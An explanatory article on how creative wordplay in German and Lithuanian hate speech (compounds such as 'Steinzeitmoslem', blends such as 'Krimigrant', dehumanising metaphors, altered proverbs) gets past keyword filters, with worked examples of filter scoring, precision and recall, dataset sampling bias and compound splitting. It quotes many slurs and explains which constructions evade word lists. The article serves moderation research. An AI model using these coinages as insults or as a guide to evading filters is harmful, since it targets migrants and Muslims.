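# Creative wordplay in hate speech: why keyword filters miss it and what automated moderation can do

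## What is creative hate speech, and how does a keyword filter work?

Creative hate speech attacks people with wording that the writer has invented or altered, rather than with an established slur. *Hate Speech Compounds in the German Immigration Discourse on Twitter* (Bick, 2025) reports a German example, *Steinzeitmoslem* ("stone-age Muslim"), from a collection of posts from 2017 to 2019, a period of heated argument over refugees. A German speaker immediately understands the insult, that Muslims are primitive. But *Steinzeit* is the normal word for the Stone Age and *Moslem* is an ordinary, slightly old-fashioned word for a Muslim, so a list of abusive words will normally contain neither. It will contain the compound only if someone has already seen it and added it.

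Wordplay is a problem for the keyword filter, a program that flags a post when a word in it matches an entry in a list called the lexicon. Forums, online games and social networks have long used such filters, which are cheap to run and easy to understand. How much wordplay weakens these filters depends partly on what they are meant to catch.

### Illegal, forbidden or merely offensive

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. The phrase "Stone-age Muslim" easily fits this description. The UN adds that this is not a legal definition, and that international human rights law has no universal one.

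The law usually sets a higher bar. International law prohibits incitement to genocide, and advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Beyond that, national laws differ a good deal. German criminal law punishes incitement of the masses (*Volksverhetzung*) and personal insult, while the United States rarely penalises hate speech at all. Most hostile posts seem to be lawful. Ruzaitė (2024), in *Creatively hateful labelling of the "Other"*, sorted 10,335 Lithuanian comments on controversial news stories and judged 103, or 1%, potentially unlawful. She judged another 5,212 offensive but not potentially unlawful. She did the sorting alone, and only a court could decide whether the 103 comments broke the law. Still, Jaki and De Smedt (2018), in *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter*, also found relatively few clearly illegal messages among more than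 50,000 tweets.

Platforms forbid much that the law allows. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules, which cover Facebook, Instagram and Threads, ban direct attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sex. The rules have two tiers, which protect migrants differently. Tier 1 bans, among other things, comparisons with insects or microbes and allegations of violent crime, and it protects migrants and refugees as such. Tier 2 bans insults, including allegations of "basic criminality", but does not protect people on the basis of immigration status alone. Bick also records *Krimigrant*, a fusion of *kriminell* ("criminal") and *Migrant*. Read literally, Meta's rules may well permit it, unless moderators treat "migrant" as a stand-in for an ethnic group, which the rules allow in some local contexts. "Stone-age Muslim" attacks people for their religion, so it seems to violate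 one tier or the other.

The remaining category is language that is rude, contemptuous or shocking but breaks neither the law nor a platform's rules, and it includes a lot of political abuse. The UN definition excludes comments on public officials and on the tenets of a faith, however nasty. Both German studies nevertheless collect insults against Angela Merkel and other politicians alongside attacks on migrants, so "hateful" in their data covers more than the UN definition does.

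### The filter, step by step

Designs vary, but a typical keyword filter works like this:

1. Normalise the letters. The program converts everything to lower case and reverses common substitutions, such as a digit standing in for a letter.
2. Split the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks.
3. Look up each word in the lexicon.
4. Add up the weights, if the lexicon has them. Some lexicons only mark a word as abusive; others give each word a number for how abusive it is.
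5. Act if the total passes a threshold: block the post, hide it or send it to a moderator.

*LDNOOBW V2*, a public collection of word lists with over 50,000 entries in 75 languages, shows what the first three steps require. Its entries are in lower case, with one expression per line. Words with accented or non-Latin characters also appear in a plain-letter transcription, and separate tables list the most common substitutions of digits and symbols for letters.

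Suppose a small lexicon gives *Gesindel* ("rabble") a weight of 0.6 and *Abschaum* ("scum") a weight of 0.8, and the threshold is 1. The filter splits the post "Dieses Gesindel ist Abschaum!" ("This rabble is scum!") into four lower-case words, finds two of them in the lexicon, and flags the post because their weights total 1.4. If the writer replaces the two insults with *Steinzeitmoslem* ("Stone Age Muslim"), which is not in the lexicon, the total is zero and the filter does not flag the post.

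Jaki and De Smedt scored their tweets using SentiWS, a lexicon that weights words by how positive or negative they are in general, not by how abusive they are. For example, *gut* ("good") scores +0.37 and *schlecht* ("bad") scores −0.77. They averaged the scores of the words in each tweet. About 32% of the hateful tweets came out negative, against 22% of a comparison set of harmless ones. Because SentiWS is only a rough substitute for an abuse lexicon, we can't infer much from this about how well a good filter would work. But it does show that the general tone of the vocabulary is a weak signal of hate, since roughly two thirds of the hateful tweets did not score as negative.

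The look-up in step 3 comes in two versions. Whole-word matching flags a word only if it is identical to an entry on the list, while substring matching flags any word that contains an entry. The choice matters a lot in German. A whole-word filter that lists *Schmarotzer* misses *Asylschmarotzer* ("asylum parasite", another word from Bick's collection), but a substring filter catches it. Substring matching also causes false alarms. *Sau* ("sow") is a common insult, and a substring filter that lists it will also flag *Sauerstoff* (oxygen) and *Dinosaurier* (dinosaur). Early English-language filters often blocked the name of the British town of Penistone for the same reason.

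Even an exact match does not establish that a post is hate speech. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful vocabulary changes over time, cites a 2017 study in which keyword matching had false-positive rates as high as 76% when used to distinguish hate speech from merely offensive language. Keyword matching also has no step for checking who is speaking or why. Meta allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it or to use one about themselves, but a keyword filter matches these uses too because the string is the same.

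### Four devices, and where each defeats the filter

A compound joins whole words into a new one. German writes compounds without a space, so step 2 outputs *steinzeitmoslem* as a single item and step 3 finds no matching entry. Substring matching catches a compound when one of its parts is abusive by itself, as in *Asylschmarotzer*, but not when all the parts are neutral. The operator could list *moslem*, but the filter would then flag every post that uses the word, including posts by Muslims about their own lives.

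A blend fuses words so that they lose or share letters. In *Krimigrant*, *kriminell* is shortened to *krimi*, whose last two letters also begin *Migrant*. Step 3 fails even with substring matching, because the string *kriminell* no longer occurs in the word. *Krimi* and *Migrant* do occur in full, but matching them doesn't help the filter, since a *Krimi* is a detective story and *Migrant* is neutral.

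A dehumanising metaphor describes people as animals, disease, waste or disaster. Bick lists the compound *Migrantenflut* ("migrant flood"), but the metaphor does not need a compound. He also lists the phrase *Überflutung mit* ("flooding with"), which the writer completes with the name of a group. The filter splits this text and looks up every word correctly, and step 4 adds nothing. The operator can hardly put "flooding" in the lexicon, since people also use the word for real floods.

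An altered proverb is a proverb, saying, quotation or title with a part changed to give it a new message. Jaki and De Smedt quote the tweet "Warum in die Ferne schweifen, wenn das Fremde liegt so nah?" The familiar line asks why one should roam far away when the good (*das Gute*) lies so near. The tweet replaces "the good" with "the foreign", which turns the line into a complaint that Germany is full of foreigners. The program misses the attack because step 2 cuts the sentence into separate words, which are harmless individually, and loses the resemblance to the proverb that made the sentence an attack.

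Compounds and blends of this kind are neologisms, or newly coined words. Linguists also use the term for an old word with a new meaning, such as *Goldstück* ("gold nugget"), which according to Bick is used as a pejorative name for an unwelcome immigrant. A metaphor or an altered proverb may contain no neologism, so counting neologisms will miss some creative attacks.

Simple misspellings are different because the word and its meaning stay the same, as in *pöse* for *böse* ("evil"), which Bick records. They cause a problem in step 1, but it is fairly easy to solve because the operator can add the variant to the lexicon or let the program accept near matches. Ruzaitė leaves deliberate misspellings out of her analysis of neologisms, although the Lithuanian comments she studies are full of them. Spelling correction cannot turn *Steinzeitmoslem* into a listed word because nothing in it is misspelt.

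Normalising can even make hate speech harder to detect. Some German users write *ISlam* with two capitals to equate the religion with the Islamic State group. Converting the word to lower case produces *islam*, which removes the only sign of hostility in the word.

### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a model trained on posts already labelled as hateful or not, so it doesn't need a hand-made list. Training gives each clue in the text a weight based on how well it predicts the label. The clues may be words or character n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive letters. Jaki and De Smedt trained such a classifier on their German tweets. A compound that doesn't appear in the training posts may still share many letter runs with words that do.

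Most language models read text as subword tokens, which are fragments of words from a fixed inventory. Depending on the inventory, *Steinzeitmoslem* might be split into *Stein*, *zeit*, *mos* and *lem*. A large language model is a general text model trained on a very large body of writing. It can judge a post from written instructions without any training on that task. An operator can ask it whether a post demeans people for their religion, even if the post uses an unfamiliar word that is on no keyword list.

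### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score all these systems in the same way. They take posts whose correct label they know and count the true positives (TP, hateful posts that the system flags), the false positives (FP, harmless posts that it flags) and the false negatives (FN, hateful posts that it misses). Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

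Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags. F1, their harmonic mean, is low if either is low. Jaki and De Smedt illustrate the tension between precision and recall with a system that marks every tweet containing *Flüchtling* ("refugee") as hateful. It would have high recall but low precision, since many people talk about refugees without hatred.

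In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful. A whole-word filter flags 50 posts, and 40 of those are hateful. Precision is 40/50, or 0.80. Recall is 40/100, or 0.40, because the other 60 hateful posts used wording that was not in the lexicon. F1 is 0.53. Accuracy would make this filter look better than it is. The filter labels 930 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would get 900 right.

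Now the operator tries to catch the compounds by switching to substring matching and adding neutral parts such as *moslem* to the lexicon. Suppose the filter then flags 30 more hateful posts and 120 more harmless ones. Recall rises to 0.70, but precision drops to 70/200, or 0.35, and F1 falls to 0.47. The filter now flags 130 harmless posts instead of 10.

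## How often does hateful posting use invented words?

In the hypothetical set above, 60 of the 100 hateful posts used wording that was not in the lexicon. Few real counts exist, and they usually cover only new words rather than everything a filter would miss. The clearest comes from Ruzaitė's study of Lithuanian comments, where about one in ten hostile comments contained a new word.

### New words in Lithuanian comments

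Ruzaitė collected comments posted under 24 news reports about groups that Lithuanian law protects from hate speech. To find neologisms, she checked words against a collection of about 980 million words of Lithuanian web text from 2014. A word counted as new if it was absent from the collection or occurred fewer than five times per million words. She also consulted an online database of Lithuanian neologisms and two slang dictionaries.

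Besides newly invented words, this definition includes old words with a new sense, such as *kebabas* ("kebab") for a person of Asian origin, and new phrases made of ordinary words. The frequency limit is also generous, since a word could occur nearly 5,000 times in a collection of that size and still qualify. Some of the neologisms were already fairly well established. One of them, a slur for Muslims, had been in the database since 2013, so a well-kept lexicon could contain it.

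| Type of comment | Comments | With a neologism | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially unlawful | 103 | 19 | 18.4% |
| Offensive | 5,212 | 536 | 10.3% |
| Neutral or unclear | 5,028 | 2 | 0.04% |

A program that recognised all these neologisms and flagged every comment containing one would flag 557 comments, of which 555 were hostile, a precision of 99.6%. But it would miss 4,760 of the 5,315 hostile comments, a recall of only 10.4%. It would do a little better on the potentially unlawful comments, but would still miss 84 of the 103, or about four in five. The flags would also be of little help in judging legality, since only 19 of the 557 flagged comments were potentially unlawful.

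The precision is very high partly because Ruzaitė counted any insult or derogatory remark as offensive, and nearly all the neologisms she found were insults, so a comment containing one was offensive almost by definition. On a general platform, people also coin words for products, illnesses and jokes, and a program that flagged every unfamiliar word would flag those too.

Most of the new words were names for the people being attacked. Ruzaitė counted 358 nouns and noun phrases, 58 verb phrases and 7 adjectives. Potentially unlawful comments differed from merely offensive ones by including a verb for violence or discrimination, such as killing people or driving them out of the country, and none of those verbs was new. One commenter demanded in everyday Lithuanian that "wild pithecanthropes" be tamed, using an old term for early humans to insult Asian people.

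The percentages are rough, partly because one person sorted the comments and 103 is a small number. Even if the 103 were a random sample of such comments, the 95% confidence interval around 18.4% would run from about 12% to 27%. Ruzaitė considers the group too small for firm conclusions. Her totals also differ slightly. She gives 10,662 comments in the abstract and 10,335 in the methods section, while the rows of her table add up to 10,343. She gives 556 comments with neologisms, but the rows add up to 557. These discrepancies don't change the percentages much.

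Leaving out deliberate misspellings probably matters more. A comment with a misspelt slur and no other unusual word counts as having no neologism, although a simple filter might well miss it. So a filter would not necessarily catch the other four fifths of the potentially unlawful comments. Some may contain listed slurs, but others may contain misspelt ones or no abusive word at all.

### German posts and Austrian compounds

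A German count that does include misspellings gives a similar figure. Nann, Udupa and Wisiorek (2024), in *Online anti-immigrant discourse in Germany*, analysed 2,355 hostile passages that fact-checkers had gathered from social media, mostly from posts written in early 2021. An anthropologist labelled the style of each passage and found word games or misspellings in 302 (13%). Sarcasm or cynicism was much more common, at 46%.

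The 13% could be too low, because each passage could have at most two style labels. If a passage was sarcastic, made an allegation and contained a pun, the pun might go unrecorded. It could also be too high, because the fact-checkers chose the passages and may have noticed striking wording more readily. A second anthropologist labelled half the passages, and agreement on style was modest, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

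Nann and colleagues also found that individual misspellings were rare because so many variants are possible, so adding one to a lexicon would catch few extra posts. They use the term "argumentative racism" for long, carefully built passages that argue from supposed facts about migrants. They think such passages can get past filters trained on obvious racism, and they found new words and wordplay in them too.

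Neither study gives a rate for altered proverbs, and we can't estimate one from their figures. A frequency check like Ruzaitė's would not find these proverbs, because every word in them may be common.

Compounds have received more attention, but the research covers which kinds are aggressive and doesn't measure how many hateful posts contain one. *Expressive German Adjective and Noun Compounds in Aggressive Discourse* (Korecky-Kröll and Dressler, 2022) examines emotionally charged compounds in informal Austrian conversations and newspapers. Negative compounds were more frequent than positive ones. Adjective compounds were more frequent overall, but noun compounds were more frequent in aggressive discourse. According to Giomi's (2023) review of the book containing the chapter, *Natalia Knoblock (ed.), The grammar of hate*, Korecky-Kröll and Dressler explain this by noting that adjective compounds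 seldom occur outside assertions. Nouns can also be used to call someone a name, which is consistent with a large majority of the Lithuanian neologisms being nouns.

Many of these Austrian compounds hardly count as invented words. *Expressive and intensifying adjective compounds in Austrian German and Danish* (Dressler, Korecky-Kröll and Basbøll, 2024) gives examples such as *saudumm* ("sow-stupid", meaning extremely stupid), in which the first part has largely lost its literal meaning and just strengthens the second. An operator could list such words, but they'd be poor evidence of hate speech, since people also use them about themselves, and *saukalt* ("sow-cold") describes the weather. In *Steinzeitmoslem*, by contrast, both parts keep their meaning, and the insult depends on the combination.

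### Most datasets begin with a list of words

Ruzaitė selected comments by news story rather than by the words they contained. Most hate speech datasets select posts by keyword, mainly because hate is rare and labelling is expensive. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that less than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. At that rate, labelling 10,000 random tweets would yield fewer than 300 hateful ones.

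It takes much less work to search for posts containing known abusive words and label only a random sample of the matches. Kapil and Ekbal, in *A Survey on Combating Hate Speech through Detection and Prevention in English*, report that researchers gathered nearly all the user-generated content in this field with keywords. But the people who label never see a post that contains none of the search words. If *Steinzeitmoslem* is the only insult in a tweet, and the search list contains only established slurs, the tweet can't enter the dataset.

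Keyword searches also return many posts that are not hate speech. In 2017, Davidson and colleagues published a set of 24,802 tweets found using words from Hatebase, an online lexicon. Labellers judged about 6% to be hate speech, 77% to be offensive but not hate speech, and 17% to be neither. A filter that flagged every tweet in this set would have a precision of about 6% for hate speech and 83% for anything offensive, including hate speech.

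The share of hateful posts in a dataset therefore depends heavily on how researchers built it. Kapil and Ekbal mention three English datasets in which 6% to 20% of the items are hateful and three others in which 50% to 60% are abusive. We can't use such figures to tell how common hate is on a platform.

Even apart from the search terms used to collect them, these datasets can't reliably show how often hateful posts use invented words. Rahman and colleagues describe a well-known Twitter dataset by Waseem and Hovy in which 31% of the tweets are hateful, but one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. A count of new words in that dataset would largely reflect the habits of two people. Choosing search terms also involves value judgements, and *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) urges researchers to acknowledge such judgements when they build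 a dataset.

### How this inflates recall

Imagine a platform with 300 hateful posts, 120 of which contain a word from the researchers' search list. The other 180 use new compounds, metaphors or plain statements instead. The platform's keyword filter uses a similar but not identical list. The operator is considering replacing the filter with a system that handles unfamiliar wording better.

| Hateful posts | Number | Caught by keyword filter | Caught by new system |
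|---|---|---|---|
| With a search word | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Without a search word | 180 | 12 | 90 |
| All | 300 | 120 | 198 |

Researchers who collect their test posts with the search list see only the first row. They measure the filter's recall as 108/120, or 90%, but its real recall on the platform is 120/300, or 40%. If the filter used the same list as the researchers, its measured recall would be 100%, because every post in their test would contain a listed word.

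The test also doesn't help an operator choose between the two systems. The new system raises real recall from 40% to 66%, but measured recall stays at 90%, so an operator who relied on the test would see no reason to pay for the new system.

The size of the inflation depends on the share of hateful posts that contain no search word, which can't be measured from a dataset built entirely from keyword matches. The Lithuanian figure of 18.4% is not an estimate of that share either, because it excludes misspelt slurs and hostile statements in ordinary words, and includes some neologisms that could already be on a keyword list.

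### Tests on other data

The same sampling problem can distort scores for classifiers that are trained and tested on these datasets. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, review several experiments that check for this by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues found that two neural networks lost more than 30 points of F1, averaged over the categories, when tested on a different Twitter hate speech dataset from the one used to train them. A year later, Swamy and colleagues found drops of 2 to 30 points for BERT, a newer language model.

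Keyword sampling doesn't fully explain these drops, because the datasets also differ in how they define hate, which topics they cover and who labelled them. Arango and colleagues traced part of the original high scores of two other classifiers to mistakes, such as using the test posts when preparing the training features. Some evidence still suggests that sampling matters. In a comparison by Wiegand and colleagues, the classifiers that transferred best were trained on datasets with less biased sampling and more explicit abuse. Swamy and colleagues instead attributed better transfer to a larger share of abusive posts, and Yin and Zubiaga conclude that the studies are too inconsistent to settle the question.

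Unfamiliar words seem common among the posts that classifiers miss. According to Yin and Zubiaga, Aken and colleagues found rare or unknown words in 30% of the missed posts from Wikipedia and 43% from Twitter. Both shares are higher than the Lithuanian and German ones, as we'd expect if new words make a post harder to detect. But the comparison is loose, because "rare or unknown" may also cover accidental misspellings and unusual names.

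Rahman and colleagues built a dataset without a keyword search. They started with a large random sample of tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older datasets. They pooled every tweet that any of these classifiers scored high enough for hate, then drew tweets at random from the pool and had three people label each one. About 14% of the 4,999 tweets in the final set were hateful, so the method was far more efficient than labelling random tweets. On the researchers' measure of how broadly a dataset covers hate, the new one scored 14.6%, against 10.4% for the best earlier one. Existing detection models did much worse on it than on the older data.

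That result supports the worry about inflated scores, but it doesn't directly measure the use of invented words. Rahman and colleagues' two examples of hateful tweets without a listed word are insults to American Republicans and liberals in ordinary English. Some definitions of hate speech would exclude both. The method also depends partly on the datasets it is meant to improve on, because a tweet with a newly invented word enters the pool only if at least one classifier trained on the older data flags it as possibly hateful.

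## Why do new compounds get past a word list?

Bick's collection of German tweets avoids the keyword sampling that distorts most hate speech datasets. For *An Annotated Social Media Corpus for German* (2020), Bick searched for very common words such as *und* ("and"), *oder* ("or") and *ist* ("is"), which occur in all kinds of posts. A tweet whose only insult was a new word therefore had about the same chance of being collected as any other tweet.

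In his 2025 study of hateful compounds, Bick gives the size of the collection as 2 billion words in the abstract and 3.7 billion in the body. The lower figure is probably closer, because the full breakdown in the 2020 paper lists 1.7 billion words of German tweets and 2.23 billion words in total, including Facebook posts and Danish text. The discrepancy matters little here, because Bick uses the tweets mainly as a source of examples and doesn't estimate what share of hateful tweets contain a compound.

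Bick used GerGram, a parser (a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence), to find the compounds. When a word is missing from its dictionary, GerGram tries to break it into parts it knows. In the 11.8 million words of tweets about immigration that Bick checked, about 10% of the words were compounds or words formed with a prefix or suffix, and 16% of those were not in the dictionary. That is roughly 190,000 words of running text, most of them presumably harmless.

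The parser labels words by meaning, for example as animals or diseases, and marks many as negative. Bick then narrowed his search to compounds containing such words and compounds in sentences that mention Muslims or migrants. The result is a classified list of over 500 examples. Since he picked them out himself, they show how people build these compounds but not how common each type is.

### Where the insult sits

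The last part of a German compound, its head, normally names the kind of thing the word refers to, and the part before it narrows this down. In *Steinzeitmoslem* ("Stone Age Muslim"), the head is *Moslem*, and *Steinzeit* narrows it down. The abuse can be in either part, in an affix, or in neither part.

In the simplest type, the first part makes the compound abusive. *Drecks-* ("dirt") and a few similar words attach to almost any noun, including nouns for things, as in *Drecksland* ("dirt-country"). Others add a specific accusation, such as *Lügen-* ("lies") in *Lügenmoslem* ("lying Muslim"). Some are neutral until combined with a particular noun. *Pseudo-* is a normal scientific prefix, but calling someone a *Pseudoflüchtling* ("pseudo-refugee") accuses them of faking a need for asylum.

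When the second part of a compound is abusive, the first part usually identifies the target. *Fressen* is the German verb for the way animals eat, so *Knoblauchfresser* ("garlic eater") insults people through what they supposedly eat. But the abusive part doesn't always keep its meaning. Bick counted 11,010 uses of *Linksfaschist* ("left-wing fascist"), where *Faschist* means little more than "dictatorial person". *Geschmacksnazis* ("taste Nazis") are people who criticise other people's clothes.

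Derogatory affixes are shorter, and they are harder to list because they also appear in harmless words. The suffix *-ling* is nearly always negative after an adjective, as in *Naivling* ("simpleton"), and Bick also found *Flutling*, a pun on "flood" and "refugee". But *Lehrling* means "apprentice", and *Flüchtling* is the ordinary word for a refugee. The country-name ending *-stan* appears in *Germanistan*, for a supposedly Islamised Germany, but also in *Flauschistan* ("Fluffyland"), a joke about a cosy home.

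Some word parts, like *sau-* in *saudumm*, are halfway between a word and an affix. Linguists call them affixoids. In *Distinguishing affixoid formations from compounds*, Ruppenhofer, Wiegand and colleagues trained classifiers to separate words containing affixoids from ordinary compounds. The best classifier reached an F1 of 74%, so even telling the two types apart is fairly hard for a program.

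Bick's fourth type is co-pejoration, in which parts that are neutral or even positive on their own combine into an insult. The German press used *Dönermorde* ("kebab murders") for a series of nationalist murders of immigrants who ran small businesses, and the word ended up demeaning the victims by reducing them to kebab sellers. The ending *-frei* ("free of") is likewise harmless after most nouns, but *asylantenfrei* ("free of asylum seekers") presents people as a contaminant.

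Bick describes the first part of *Steinzeitmoslem* as negative, because calling someone Stone Age is an insult. But a keyword filter treats the word the same as one made of two neutral parts.

### Twenty thousand words from three hundred parts

Suppose hostile writers make compounds from 200 first parts, mostly names for groups, and 100 second parts, such as animals, diseases and types of criminal. Any first part can combine with any second part, so there are 200 × 100 = 20,000 possible compounds. An operator who adds ten of them to the word list every working day would need about eight years to list them all. Each new second part would add another 200 compounds.

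Longer compounds make the number of possible words grow much faster. Bick found the three-part compound *Migrantenheuschreckenplage* ("migrant locust plague"). With 200 choices for the first part and 100 for each of the other two, there are 2 million possible words, before counting plurals and other endings.

People use a surprising number of the possible combinations, though not all of them. In one table, Bick crosses 16 first parts, mostly names for targets, with 11 words for diseases and symptoms, and about half of the 176 possible compounds occurred in the tweets he studied. A similar table for animals gave about the same result. These are popular targets and insults, so the share would probably be lower for a broader list. But even if people used only a tenth of the 20,000 possible words, the operator would have 2,000 to find.

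Existing word lists cover compounds poorly. In *Detecting Derogatory Compounds*, Wiegand, Wolf and Ruppenhofer (2019) found that Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, contained 97% of the single words in an earlier lexicon of insults, but less than 17% of the German derogatory compounds they had gathered from websites. The comparison is slightly uneven because the earlier lexicon was in English, but the gap is very large.

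A filter can't flag every unfamiliar compound either, because ordinary German is full of them. *A Joint Approach to Compound Splitting and Idiomatic Compound Detection* (Krotova, Aksenov and Artemova, 2020) cites a study of 28 million words of German news in which 47% of the different words were compounds, and 83% of those compounds occurred five times or fewer.

### Matching part of a word

With substring matching, a list doesn't need an entry for every compound, at least when one part is abusive by itself. A single entry such as *schmarotzer* catches every compound that contains it, including ones nobody has written yet. A hundred entries could cover all 20,000 words if every second part were an insult by itself.

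Programmers call the false alarms from substring matching, such as *Sau* in *Dinosaurier*, the Scunthorpe problem. Techdirt's *The Scunthorpe Problem, And Why AI Is Not A Silver Bullet* (2018) traces the name to 1996, when a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains a four-letter obscenity. Years later, Google's SafeSearch apparently filtered out local businesses for the same reason.

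Filters can also block people's names. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* reproduces a report about a hashtag filter that would not suggest the name of the British political adviser Dominic Cummings. The filter suggested misspelt versions of his surname instead, which helped them trend.

German offers many more opportunities for false matches, partly because its words are long. Bick's table includes the animals *Schaf* ("sheep") and *Affe* ("ape"). If an operator lists both, the filter will find them in *#WirSchaffenDas* ("we can do it"), Angela Merkel's phrase about taking in refugees, because the verb *schaffen* contains both words. The filter would then flag tweets that welcome refugees as animal insults.

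The operator could require the match to come at the end of the word, where the head is. That removes the hashtag, but *Waffe* ("weapon") and *Giraffe* still end in *affe*. Exceptions for these words would help only until someone coins a new compound ending in *Waffe*. It would be better to check that *affe* is a meaningful part of the word and not just a run of letters in it.

### Splitting the compound

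Compound splitting does this by breaking a word into its component words before the filter looks them up. Koehn and Knight, in *Empirical Methods for Compound Splitting*, published an influential method in 2003. They wanted to improve machine translation, since a program that has never seen a compound may still be able to translate its parts. The basic version works like this:

1. Count how often each word occurs in a large body of text. Koehn and Knight used 20 million words of German from the European Parliament.
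2. List every way to cover the whole compound with known words of at least three letters. The letters *s* or *es* may appear between two words, because German often inserts them at a joint.
3. Score each split by the geometric mean of its parts' counts. For *n* parts, multiply the counts and take the *n*th root.
4. Choose the option with the highest score, which may be to leave the word whole.

Step 2 prevents the filter from flagging *Giraffe* for containing *affe* ("ape"). The program can't split the word into *gir* and *affe*, because *gir* is not a German word. *Waffe* ("weapon") isn't split either, because *w* is not a word.

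Koehn and Knight illustrate the scoring with *Aktionsplan* ("action plan"):

| Option | Counts of the parts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| aktionsplan | 852 | 852 |
| aktion + (s) + plan | 960 and 710 | √(960 × 710) = 825.6 |
| aktions + plan | 5 and 710 | √(5 × 710) = 59.6 |
| akt + ion + (s) + plan | 224, 1 and 710 | ∛(224 × 1 × 710) = 54.2 |

The second option is the correct split, but the unbroken word scores slightly higher. The method also makes the opposite mistake of splitting *Freitag* ("Friday") into *frei* ("free") and *Tag* ("day"), because those two words are much more common than the name of the day.

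The first mistake, leaving a compound whole, is less of a problem for new insults. *Aktionsplan* stays whole because members of parliament use it constantly. A newly coined word has a count of zero, so keeping it whole isn't an option. If *Asyl* and *Schmarotzer* both occur in the text, the program will split *Asylschmarotzer* correctly, and an ordinary whole-word lookup will then find the insult.

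Unnecessary splits are a bigger concern. Koehn and Knight tested the method on 3,498 words, of which 202 needed splitting. It split 175 of these correctly, but it also split 122 words that should have stayed whole, so its precision was only 57%. A more elaborate version, which checks the parts against English translations and excludes parts such as prepositions and articles, raised precision to 94% and recall from 87% to 90%. However, it falls back on the counts for words missing from the translated text, which will usually include newly invented insults.

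Later programs split compounds more reliably. Krotova and colleagues compared several on compounds from GermaNet, a large German word database. Two older programs split 88% and 91% correctly, and a neural network that reads one letter at a time reached 96%. Versions of the network that read subword tokens reached only 73% to 83%. Linking letters still caused errors. One of the older programs split *Gruppenerste* ("top of the group") into *Gruppe* and the meaningless *nerste*.

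*CompoundPiece* (Minixhofer, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2023) extended compound splitting to 56 languages. Large language models split compounds poorly in its tests, especially when a subword token spanned the boundary between two words. A smaller model that reads text byte by byte and was trained specifically for this task did better than all earlier single-language tools.

GerGram also seems to work reasonably well on tweets, which are messier than database entries. Bick reports that for compounds missing from its dictionary, about 3% of its high-confidence analyses were wrong, compared with about 17% of its low-confidence ones. Spelling errors or missing spaces often caused the low-confidence errors. GerGram's mistakes include splitting *Profiteure* ("profiteers") into *Profi* ("professional") and *teuer* ("expensive").

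### When both parts are harmless

Even a perfect compound splitter doesn't help if the lexicon contains neither part. The splitter turns *Steinzeitmoslem* into *Steinzeit* and *Moslem*, but the filter finds neither word in its lexicon, so the compound still scores zero.

The basic counting method may not even split the word into *Steinzeit* ("Stone Age") and *Moslem*. Suppose *Steinzeit* occurs 20 times in the text, *Moslem* 50 times, *Stein* ("stone") 300 times and *Zeit* ("time") 9,000 times. The two-part split scores √(20 × 50), or about 32. The split into *Stein*, *Zeit* and *Moslem* scores ∛(300 × 9,000 × 50), or about 513. The program therefore chooses "stone", "time" and "Muslim", and even the reference to the Stone Age is lost.

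Many derogatory compounds are made of words that are not derogatory by themselves. Wiegand and colleagues examined the test posts of GermEval, a German dataset for research on abusive language. Of the abusive posts with at least one derogatory expression, 39% contained a derogatory compound. In 58% of the derogatory compounds, neither part was derogatory by itself. A filter that split every compound correctly and checked the parts against a complete list of derogatory words would therefore still miss more than half of them. GermEval covers abuse in general, so the share could be different for hate speech alone.

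Wiegand and colleagues also tested how much a compound's parts reveal about whether it is derogatory. They built a set of 3,500 German compounds, 382 of them derogatory, in groups of 20 that shared a head. In English, such a group might contain "booze hound", "fox hound" and "stag hound". Every part was harmless by itself, so a classifier could not identify the derogatory compounds just by recognising an insult inside them.

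The classifiers relied mainly on word embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word occurs. A classifier that used only the first part of each compound reached an F1 of 60.2, and one that used only the second part reached 57.0. An embedding of the whole compound raised F1 to 74.7, but adding the parts to it lowered F1 to 69.0. The way people use the whole compound was apparently much more informative than its parts.

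A program can learn an embedding of a whole word only if the word occurs often enough in its training text. Wiegand and colleagues used a collection of about 30 billion words and obtained embeddings for only 60% of their compounds. When they estimated the missing embeddings from the compounds' parts, F1 rose by only one point, to 75.7. A newly invented compound also lacks a learned embedding, because it does not occur often enough in the training text.

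The meaning of a compound can be hard to work out from its parts even when no abuse is involved. The parts of *Erbsensuppe* ("pea soup") explain the word, but "jealousy" is hard to guess from the parts of *Eifersucht*, which are *Eifer* ("zeal") and *Sucht* ("addiction"). *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde, 2025) tested whether the language model BERT represents this difference. The study compared measurements from inside the model with people's ratings of how much each part contributes to the meaning of 868 compounds, all split correctly in advance.

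The best correlations were 0.33 for first parts and 0.43 for second parts, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking. The same method had given 0.55 and 0.65 for English. Miletić and colleagues suggest that German is harder because its speakers form compounds more freely, making the individual parts more ambiguous, although the two languages' test words also differed. They tested one fairly small model without training it for the task, so the result is weak evidence about today's large models. But it does show that a model can be given the correct split and still miss the compound's meaning.

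### Target and insult in one word

A compound can also make hate speech easier to detect. The sentence "The refugees say their landlord is a parasite" contains a word for a group and an insult, but the insult is about the landlord. A program that looks for both words in the same post will wrongly flag this sentence unless it also analyses the grammar. It is much less likely to make this mistake with *Asylschmarotzer*, because the insult and its target are in the same word.

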